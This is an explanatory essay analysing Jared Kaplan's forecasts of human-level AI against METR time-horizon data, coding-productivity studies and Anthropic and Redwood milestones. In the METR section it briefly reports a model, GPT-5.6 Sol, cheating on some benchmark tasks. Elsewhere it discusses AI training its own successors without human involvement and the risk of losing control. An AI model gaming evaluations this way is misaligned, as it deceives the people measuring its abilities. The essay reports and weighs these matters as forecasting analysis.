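# Jared Kaplan's forecasts of AI matching humans at most intellectual work

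## What has Kaplan predicted, and when does each forecast fall due?

Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist and the co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote his Harvard doctorate under the particle theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed, finished it in 2009 and later joined the physics faculty at Johns Hopkins University, according to the biographical page *Jared Kaplan*. In AI he is best known for a 2020 paper on scaling laws that he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI. A scaling law describes the regular way a model's error changes with its size and with the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

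Since 2023 Kaplan has said publicly several times that AI may soon match or exceed people at most intellectual work. He often uses the loose term "human-level AI" for this, and he usually gives a timeframe in years.

Kaplan put the idea to the US Senate in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). Six months later he gave a talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?* (2024), to physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with an abstract and slides. Azhar (2025) interviewed him for the podcast Exponential View in *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* A week after the episode appeared, he gave *Human Level AI by 2030* (2025) at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, and in June he gave *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025) at an event of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The Guardian published an interview with him, *Ultimate Risk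 AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*, on 2 December 2025. The following month Wolchover (2026) quoted him on the future of physicists in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, an article in Quanta Magazine.

Some of these are capability forecasts, meaning that AI will be able to do certain work, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Others are replacement forecasts, meaning that AI will do the work in place of people. Each dated forecast falls due within a window of dates, counted from the day of publication.

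| Date and source | Forecast | Kind | Stated confidence | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Dec 2023, Senate statement (Kaplan) | Impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions "could start to arrive soon" | Effect on society | "perhaps in the coming decade" | By Dec 2033 |
| 5 June 2024, CERN abstract (Kaplan) | AI "better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade" | Capability | "plausible" | By the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades |
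| 5 June 2024, CERN slides (Kaplan) | "capable of automating knowledge work in ~5 years" | Capability | None; a premise inside an objection | About June 2029 |
| 1 April 2025, podcast notes (Azhar) | Human-level AI "in 2-3 years instead of by 2030" | Capability | "likely", in the show's words | April 2027 to April 2028 |
| 8 April 2025, Perimeter talk (Kaplan) | "Human Level AI by 2030" (title) | Capability | None in the title | By 2030 |
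| 16 June 2025, Y Combinator talk (Kaplan) | "the Road to Human-Level AI" (title) | Capability | None in the title | No date in the title |
| 2 Dec 2025, Guardian interview | AI capable of "most white-collar work" in two to three years | Capability | None | Dec 2027 to Dec 2028 |
| 2 Dec 2025, Guardian interview | A decision on letting AI train its own successors | Timing of a decision | "could" come | 2027 to 2030 |
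| 26 Jan 2026, Quanta (Wolchover) | "theoretical physicists will mostly be replaced with AI" in two or three years | Replacement | 50% | Jan 2028 to Jan 2029 |
| 26 Jan 2026, Quanta (Wolchover) | If anyone is building a collider in ten years, AI will be building it | Replacement | None | About Jan 2036 |

None of the two-to-three-year windows has opened yet. The earliest opens in April 2027.

The older forecasts are more tentative than they look in a table. In the Senate statement, Kaplan used "we" to speak for the company and said only that a very large impact might *start* within ten years. He also warned the senators that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work "has been wrong".

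The five-year figure from CERN comes from a slide on which Kaplan listed objections to his own view. One objection was that if AI will be able to automate knowledge work in about five years, its share of the economy should already be much larger. Kaplan never presented the five years as a prediction in its own right. But the objection would have had no force for him unless he expected something similar, so it seems fair to count the figure as a forecast, with a less precise date than the others.

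### The Guardian interview

Kaplan's most widely repeated forecast was almost an aside in an interview mainly about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and train their own successors without human work. He called the choice of whether to allow this "the biggest decision" and urged governments and society to engage with it. Allowing it could set off a beneficial "intelligence explosion", as the Guardian reported, or be the moment when people lose control. He thought the decision could come between 2027 and 2030.

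Kaplan said that AI systems would be capable of doing "most white-collar work" in two to three years. White-collar work is paid work done mainly with information, such as law, finance, administration, software and research. The newspaper quotes only those three words and paraphrases the rest, including the timeframe, so a reader cannot tell whether Kaplan said "will" or "could", or whether he hedged. He also did not define "most", which might mean most tasks, most working hours or most occupations, and AI could reach those thresholds years apart.

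He added that his six-year-old son would never be better than an AI at academic work. This forecast has no due date. It holds only if AI is already ahead of the boy, who will turn eighteen around 2037, and stays ahead of him at every age. Kaplan acknowledged that he might be wrong about the whole trend, since progress "could all plateau".

The date of the self-improvement decision depends on how strictly one defines self-improvement. Kaplan was worried about a process without people in it. Futurism's *Risky Business* quotes him from the interview as saying that "once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know". Some of his colleagues use the term more broadly. Booth's *Behind my first TIME cover* describes three days inside Anthropic for a March 2026 cover story on how Claude speeds up the research behind the next Claude. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told TIME for that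 story that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already present, a remark repeated in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. By Hubinger's definition, self-improvement began before Kaplan's window opened, but the decision Kaplan had in mind still lies ahead.

He has since acted on that worry by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of AI companies, in July 2026. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, with Kaplan third (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to build them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Kaplan's signature adds no date to the table, but it fits what he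 told the Guardian, since he expects a decision on self-improvement as early as 2027 and so has reason to want the tools in 2026.

### Capability, replacement and probability

Kaplan's white-collar forecast, as the Guardian reported it, is about what AI will be able to do, not who will hold the jobs. Futurism mistakenly read it as agreement with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI could take over half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

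The claims about capability and replacement need different tests. To test capability, qualified judges compare how an AI and a group of professionals do the same representative work, without knowing which results are which. Replacement is measured through payrolls, hiring and the division of working hours. An AI could pass the capability test in every office occupation years before employers replace anyone, because of cost, liability, regulation or habit. Employers could also cut staff before AI can do the work, because they expect that it will. So neither a rise in unemployment among office workers nor full employment in December 2028 would by itself settle whether Kaplan was right.

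In his forecast about physicists, Kaplan did speak of replacement. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on a physics blog, grants for the sake of argument that an AI could reliably write papers physicists found as appealing as those of Edward Witten, one of the most admired theorists alive. Even then, nobody could fire Witten, who is retired, and he would probably keep writing. Universities hire people who can win grants, and AIs will not apply for them. Physicists might hand most of their own work to AI, but 4gravitons expects this to spread unevenly, with some subfields banning AI content and others embracing it. Administrators who want to cut funding can already cite AI as a reason, though no system yet writes papers like Witten's.

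This seems right about the word "replaced", but it doesn't affect the Quanta forecast's claim about capability. Kaplan told Wolchover that AI would match the papers of people like Witten and Arkani-Hamed "pretty autonomously", and a panel of physicists could test that without considering whether AI had taken anyone's job. The collider forecast is less clear. Physicists "build" a collider today by hiring contractors, and as 4gravitons pointed out in reply to a reader, Kaplan may have meant that AI will take over this managing role or that robots will pour the concrete.

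People tend to base their expectations about jobs on what they think AI will be able to do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and US adults separate questions about AI capability and unemployment. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similar. The survey measures beliefs, so it cannot show whether more capable AI will lead to higher unemployment.

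Only one of Kaplan's forecasts carries a numerical probability, the 50% for physicists. The rest use "perhaps", "plausible" or "could", or have no qualifier, and the "likely" of April 2025 comes from the podcast's notes. If theorists are still doing most of theoretical physics in January 2029, that won't refute his forecast, because he gave that outcome an even chance. It would take many such forecasts to judge whether events he gives a 50% chance happen about half the time. He also gave a single probability for "two or three years", which covers both January 2028 and January 2029, though an even chance by the earlier date is a bolder claim.

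### How the dates moved

Kaplan's forecasts moved earlier between 2024 and 2025. The CERN slides point to about June 2029 for knowledge work, and the podcast notes point to between April 2027 and April 2028 for human-level AI. The date moved up by 14 to 26 months in less than a year. The notes present this as a change of mind ("instead of by 2030") and mention AI's growing ability to handle tasks that would take people hours or days.

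The title of the Perimeter talk a week later is consistent with the podcast, since anything that arrives in 2027 or 2028 will also have arrived by 2030. The title is also weak evidence of what Kaplan believed that week, because he carried it over from the year before. In his CERN slides, he traces versions of the talk back to 2019 and jokes that next year's title will be "buy canned goods and tin foil hats".

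Kaplan gave a timeframe of two to three years in both April and December 2025. If both forecasts are about the same thing, the predicted window moved eight months later over those eight months.

That reading is doubtful. The podcast forecast is about "human-level AI" and the Guardian one about "most white-collar work", and Kaplan has not said that he treats them as equivalent. He became more cautious by more than eight months if office work is the easier target, but perhaps not at all if it is the harder one. Both wordings are also second-hand. And "two to three years" is a rough range spanning a whole year, so a change of a few months in either direction would not show.

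Kaplan's two forecasts about physics make a better comparison, because both are in his own words. In June 2024 he found it plausible that AI would surpass people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. By January 2026 he gave a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace physicists about one to three years sooner than that, depending on which ends of the two time windows are compared. He seems to have grown more confident, but "plausible" isn't a specific probability, and he might have given similar odds in 2024 if asked.

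### Does Kaplan gain from saying this?

Kaplan has, or at least could have, a financial interest in his forecasts. The Guardian described him as a co-owner of a company worth $180bn, and a company's value rises if investors believe its product will soon do most office work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public that year. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it plays up the dangers of AI to win rules that slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. On Sacks's account, Kaplan's warnings about AI also benefit the company. 4gravitons asked whether Kaplan believes his forecast about physicists or "is just hyping up his company", and left the question open.

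The best evidence that Kaplan's forecasts are more than a sales pitch is his CERN talk, where he gave an audience of physicists reasons to doubt them. He called a shortage of training data "a real concern", though not one he expected to stop progress. He thought the most compelling reason to doubt rapid progress was probably that AI is a small part of the economy. To the question of whether he was "just crazy", he answered "Definitely possible!" and called it a huge source of doubt. Near the end he considered the case in which progress is "half as rapid as I expect". On the simplest reading, that would turn five years into ten and move the automation of knowledge work to 2034.

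But this reply is only partly convincing. Kaplan already co-owned Anthropic in 2024, and in the same slides he urged physicists to work on AI, telling them that newcomers from physics had an advantage over established researchers. Academics are also potential recruits, and they respond well to candour about doubts.

According to a January 2026 Fortune headline, Anthropic's co-founders are giving away 80% of their wealth. That weakens personal enrichment as a motive for Kaplan's forecasts, but he may still want his company to win, and the gift is worth more if it does. In a survey by Sacher and colleagues, 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. This suggests that Kaplan's optimism is at least ordinary where he works, which makes it more likely that he means what he says. But people who expect fast progress are the most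 likely to join an AI company, and once there they have both inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome, so their agreement is weak evidence that his dates are right.

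## What are the forecasts based on, and have task length and coding kept pace?

Kaplan explained his reasoning to an audience at Y Combinator in June 2025. He said AI researchers had found a simple way to make AI systematically better, and "we're turning that crank". He said they had not suddenly become cleverer.

Kaplan argues that both phases of AI training, pre-training and reinforcement learning, improve predictably with more computing power, and that this lets AI handle longer and longer tasks. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned good scores. He thinks the abilities AI still lacks are within reach.

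### From scaling laws to longer tasks

For pre-training, Kaplan relies on the scaling laws from his 2020 paper. One of them relates a model's error to its size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and N_c is a constant the researchers fitted to their data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The law applies when the model has enough data and training for size to be the limiting factor. With ten times as many parameters, the loss falls by about 16%, because 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

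The returns are poor but very regular. Kaplan said the trends were as precise as anything in physics or astronomy and held over many orders of magnitude, so he expected them to continue. When asked what would convince him that the curve was changing, he said he would first suspect a mistake in the training, because that had often been the cause before. This is a sensible habit for someone who trains models, but it might make him slow to notice if scaling stopped working.

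Kaplan's evidence on reinforcement learning came from the researcher Andy Jones, who trained programs to play a simple board game called Hex. Jones plotted their playing strength as he scaled up the training and got very straight lines. But much office work has no outcome as clear as winning a board game.

Kaplan then turned to the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. The research non-profit METR had found that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, Kaplan said, AI might within a few years do tasks that take people weeks, months or even years. Eventually, he said, millions of models working together might do the work of the whole scientific community.

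Kaplan thought that what remained before human-level AI was "relatively simple". In his view, models needed to know an organisation as well as someone who had worked there for years, and they needed memory to keep track of long tasks. They also needed better oversight, meaning training signals that could reward good work that no test can score, such as a good joke or good taste in research. Without a better method, developers could keep building harder tasks and training models on them, and he thought there was enough money in AI to pay for this. He hoped for a more efficient approach in which one AI model supervises another and gives it feedback during the task, because training an AI to become a professor would otherwise mean waiting six or seven years to see whether it got tenure.

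The scaling law predicts error on text, but nobody has a formula that turns a 16% lower loss into the ability to audit a company or run a legal case. The law also doesn't predict dates, so Kaplan's timeframe of a few years depends on the time-horizon trend, an observed pattern without an agreed explanation.

An audience member asked why task length should grow exponentially when the loss improves so slowly. "I don't know," Kaplan replied. He guessed that long tasks depend on noticing and fixing one's own mistakes, so a model that catches one more mistake might get twice as far before getting stuck, without being much more intelligent. "But those are just words," he added.

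### How METR measures the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, had each AI attempt every task about eight times, and fitted a curve to the results:

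p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each AI its own h and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works. AIs usually finish several times faster than people.

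The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This is the seven-month doubling time Kaplan cited.

Task length has grown faster since then. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 report on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's best model could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. These figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second.

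The first year's data probably make the trend look faster than it is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Within that range, a small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a model's time horizon a lot. Outside it, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. The rise in time horizon from an hour and a half to 12 hours lies wholly outside that range, which makes the four-month figure more credible.

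Task length has therefore more than kept pace with the trend Kaplan was using. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of about five hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The jump surprised even people who follow the data closely. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

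### When the models outgrew the test

The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks long enough that the newest models fail them. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next model, a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

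METR had a different problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these measurements robust.

That month METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of its abilities. The model solved some tasks no public model had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged it "roughly on-trend", based partly on evidence from Anthropic. In November METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. Anthropic reviewed that text before METR published it.

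METR updated its chart on 20 November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Kaplan had said 17 months earlier that models lacked the ability to do this kind of fuzzy task, and on this evidence they still lack it.

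The human times behind the chart are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of growth is therefore better established than any model's horizon.

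Other coding benchmarks don't measure tasks by how long they take people. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra on a software-engineering index from the research group Epoch AI. Such an index can rank models, but its points don't correspond to hours of work, so they don't help estimate when Kaplan's forecasts might come true.

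### Extending the trend to a month of work

If the trend continues, the time horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. A natural target is a working month of 167 hours. From 12 hours in March 2026, this is log2(167/12), or 3.8, doublings away. That takes about 15 months at four months per doubling, and 27 months at seven. Kwa and colleagues, writing in 2025, had expected AI to reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

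The answer depends heavily on the starting point, as the table shows.

| Time horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (central reading, 50% success) | 3.8 | June 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 5.3 hours (low end of the interval) | 5.0 | November 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 66 hours (high end of the interval) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
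| 1 hour 10 minutes (80% success) | 7.2 | Mid-2028 | May 2030 |
| 7 minutes (an imagined field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter) | 10.4 | September 2029 | April 2032 |

The central reading fits Kaplan's two-to-three-year windows well. But a 50% success rate is too low for a lot of work, such as preparing tax returns, and checking the work can take nearly as long as doing it. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, and Opus 4.6's was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. At that success rate, AI reaches tasks that take a person a working month within the Guardian window only if the doubling time stays near four months.

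Even that may be optimistic, since the gap between the two measures has been widening. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.6 the difference was about tenfold. The 50% horizon rose from 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months later, while the 80% horizon rose only from 55 to 70 minutes. In the forum discussion *METR Time Horizons*, one participant took the widening gap as a sign that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% readings.

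The gap also suggests that Kaplan's guess about self-correction is incomplete. If an AI had a constant chance per hour of making a mistake it couldn't recover from, halving that chance would double its horizon, as he suggested, but its 80% horizon would always be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is much wider. Tasks of the same length seem to differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI, so the rate of missed mistakes can't fully explain the horizons.

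METR's own data support this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes the 50% figure somewhat less damning, because an employer who learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes could hand those over, though people would still have to do the others.

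A more serious objection, I think many readers would say, is that the tasks are mostly software.

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. AI scored substantially lower when METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

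The human times also come from people who are new to the project. On a small set of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would suggest. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would equal roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work for an experienced employee, who has the organisational knowledge that Kaplan said models lacked.

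METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined tasks outside software, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field where AI's horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software lags by 6.6 doublings, which is more than two years even at the faster rate. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard expected of an employee on real tasks at Epoch AI.

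### Has coding sped up as much as the models have improved?

Kaplan's argument should come true first in programming, because tests can score code automatically. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025, Fortune reported. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the company's most capable model (VibeCodeHQ).

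Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, estimated how much producing eight times as much code speeds up research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The speedup falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with high-stakes code, and to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

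His estimate assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most useful. They may instead produce code that hardly matters, because AI makes it easy and fun to write. But he also left out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis, which could partly explain why his estimate differs from the staff's own estimate of four.

There are good reasons to discount what people say about their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and thought it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who know how unreliable such answers can be, gave the lowest value estimates of any group (METR (2026)).

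They had learned this from a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial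 therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and its results neither confirm nor rule out the large gains reported at Anthropic.

METR's newest experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and an AI to do it with. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone used an AI, the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. It does suggest that four months of progress can make a large practical difference to a programmer, at least on a task judged by running time.

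## Is AI reaching the level of top researchers by the dates Kaplan and Anthropic gave?

Anthropic has a forecast of its own, and it is bolder than Kaplan's. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House science office its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the public summary, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering
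- use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
- reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a very capable employee would
- act on the physical world through digital connections, by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools

Kaplan's white-collar forecast is due between December 2027 and December 2028, at least nine months after Anthropic's date for powerful AI. It also sets a lower bar, since someone can be a good accountant without being able to do Nobel-winning work. If powerful AI arrived on Anthropic's date, Kaplan's forecast would come true early, because a system with the first three properties could do most office work. Kaplan could still be right if Anthropic's date passes without it.

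Kaplan's forecast was already later than Anthropic's in the spring of 2025. On a podcast less than a month after Anthropic's submission, he predicted human-level AI no earlier than April 2027.

### How the company's dates have moved

Anthropic's date came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has since given later ones. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI might be only one to two years away. The following month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% sure of reaching it within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer".

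If the June sentence is a forecast, it means some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The latest date in Amodei's range has moved about 15 months later in 15 months, because he has kept saying "a year or two". That shift has also brought him close to Kaplan's podcast forecast.

Amodei told Patel that his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He was much more confident about coding. Nobel Prizes go to discoveries like CRISPR, so his doubt applies to the hardest part of Anthropic's definition.

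Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, has estimated the odds of a narrower event: a frontier model that trains its own successor with no human involved. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave this about a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and at least 60% by the end of 2028. Clark didn't expect it in 2026. These odds are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's date of early 2027 for powerful AI. An AI that matched the best computer scientists on tasks lasting weeks should be able to do AI research, so Clark presumably thinks the chance of powerful AI by that date is well under 30%.

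Clark thinks most AI research is unglamorous engineering in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up a small training program. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program run four times as fast. Claude's average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. But AI did worse than human teams on PostTrainBench, a test of improving small language models through further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, while the human teams scored 51%.

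He held back from predicting 2027 because AI had not yet shown much creativity. His example was a Gemini model that mathematicians had used on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the team found mildly interesting. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a related objection from the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who expects AI to take over the work of junior research scientists but not to have the research taste needed to plan a long series of breakthroughs.

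Clark has said that if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency. If his odds are right, the decision about self-improvement that Kaplan expects between 2027 and 2030 will probably come in the first half of that period.

### The milestones that should have come first

In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. To make the forecast precise, Redwood took powerful AI to mean systems that could automate nearly all AI research, nearly all the remote scientific work at most companies in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. Redwood will count the forecast as false if AI clearly can't do these things at the start of July 2027.

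Redwood also wanted earlier signs, but the only nearer one it found was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Redwood thought this had not come true, but Amodei told Patel that it had, at Anthropic and at many of its customers. Redwood found no other nearer predictions, so it made its own schedule by compressing *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027.

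| Date | What AI should be able to do | Speed-up of research engineers | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Complete most tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Complete most tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times | Speed-up plausible, task length well above trend |
| September 2026 | Complete most tasks that take many months | About 5 times | No public evidence |
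| December 2026 | Automate research engineering | Not stated | Not met on public evidence |
| February 2027 | Automate AI research as a whole | Not stated | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI | Not stated | Not yet due |

To compare the schedule with METR's time horizons, Redwood guessed that AI's horizon on a company's own engineering tasks is half its horizon on METR's tasks, so two working weeks, or 80 hours, correspond to 160 hours on METR's scale. A horizon that doubles every four months from 12 hours in March 2026 reaches only about 20 hours in June and 57 in December. Even from 66 hours, the top of METR's confidence interval, it would have reached about 110 by June.

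The speed-ups look better for Anthropic's forecast. Kwa estimates that AI makes research at the company about 2.5 times faster, which is close to the June milestone, though the estimate covers more than engineering. But research engineering is not yet automated, judging by how models did on Hong's real tasks and METR's test-design exercise.

Redwood's forecast was also too cautious. It expected METR's trend to reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, but in May METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Public evidence lags behind because companies keep their strongest models private. Still, powerful AI by March would require a sudden jump in capabilities, and the 6% probability Redwood gave it now looks more accurate than the 50% Redwood assumed Anthropic had in mind.

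### Papers as good as Witten's

Kaplan's forecast about physicists is easier to test, because physicists are already publishing work done with AI. The 50% chance he gave Wolchover covers three claims, about the quality of AI's papers (as good as Edward Witten's), its autonomy (it writes them "pretty autonomously") and the replacement of physicists.

4gravitons suggests judging whether AI papers are "as good as Witten's" by what physicists get from his: inspiring ideas, clear writing and very few mistakes. The standard can't be whether a paper is correct about nature. In 1981 Witten suggested that undiscovered particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson might explain why its mass is so small compared with the energies of quantum gravity. The Large Hadron Collider should have produced such particles, but it found none.

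The most impressive candidate so far is OpenAI's work on quantum field theory, announced on 26 October 2026. Yang–Mills theories, which date from 1954, describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use them with well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI announced a proof for several theories, including quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong nuclear force. It also claimed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", as quoted by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit on his blog, Not Even Wrong.

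OpenAI gave the material to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee to check it. The committee began with pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out quarks and other matter. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In their 25 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The original formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

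OpenAI has therefore proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The committee released the remaining material the same day without assessing it, so it is not yet known whether its theorems match the claims about quarks and the Standard Model.

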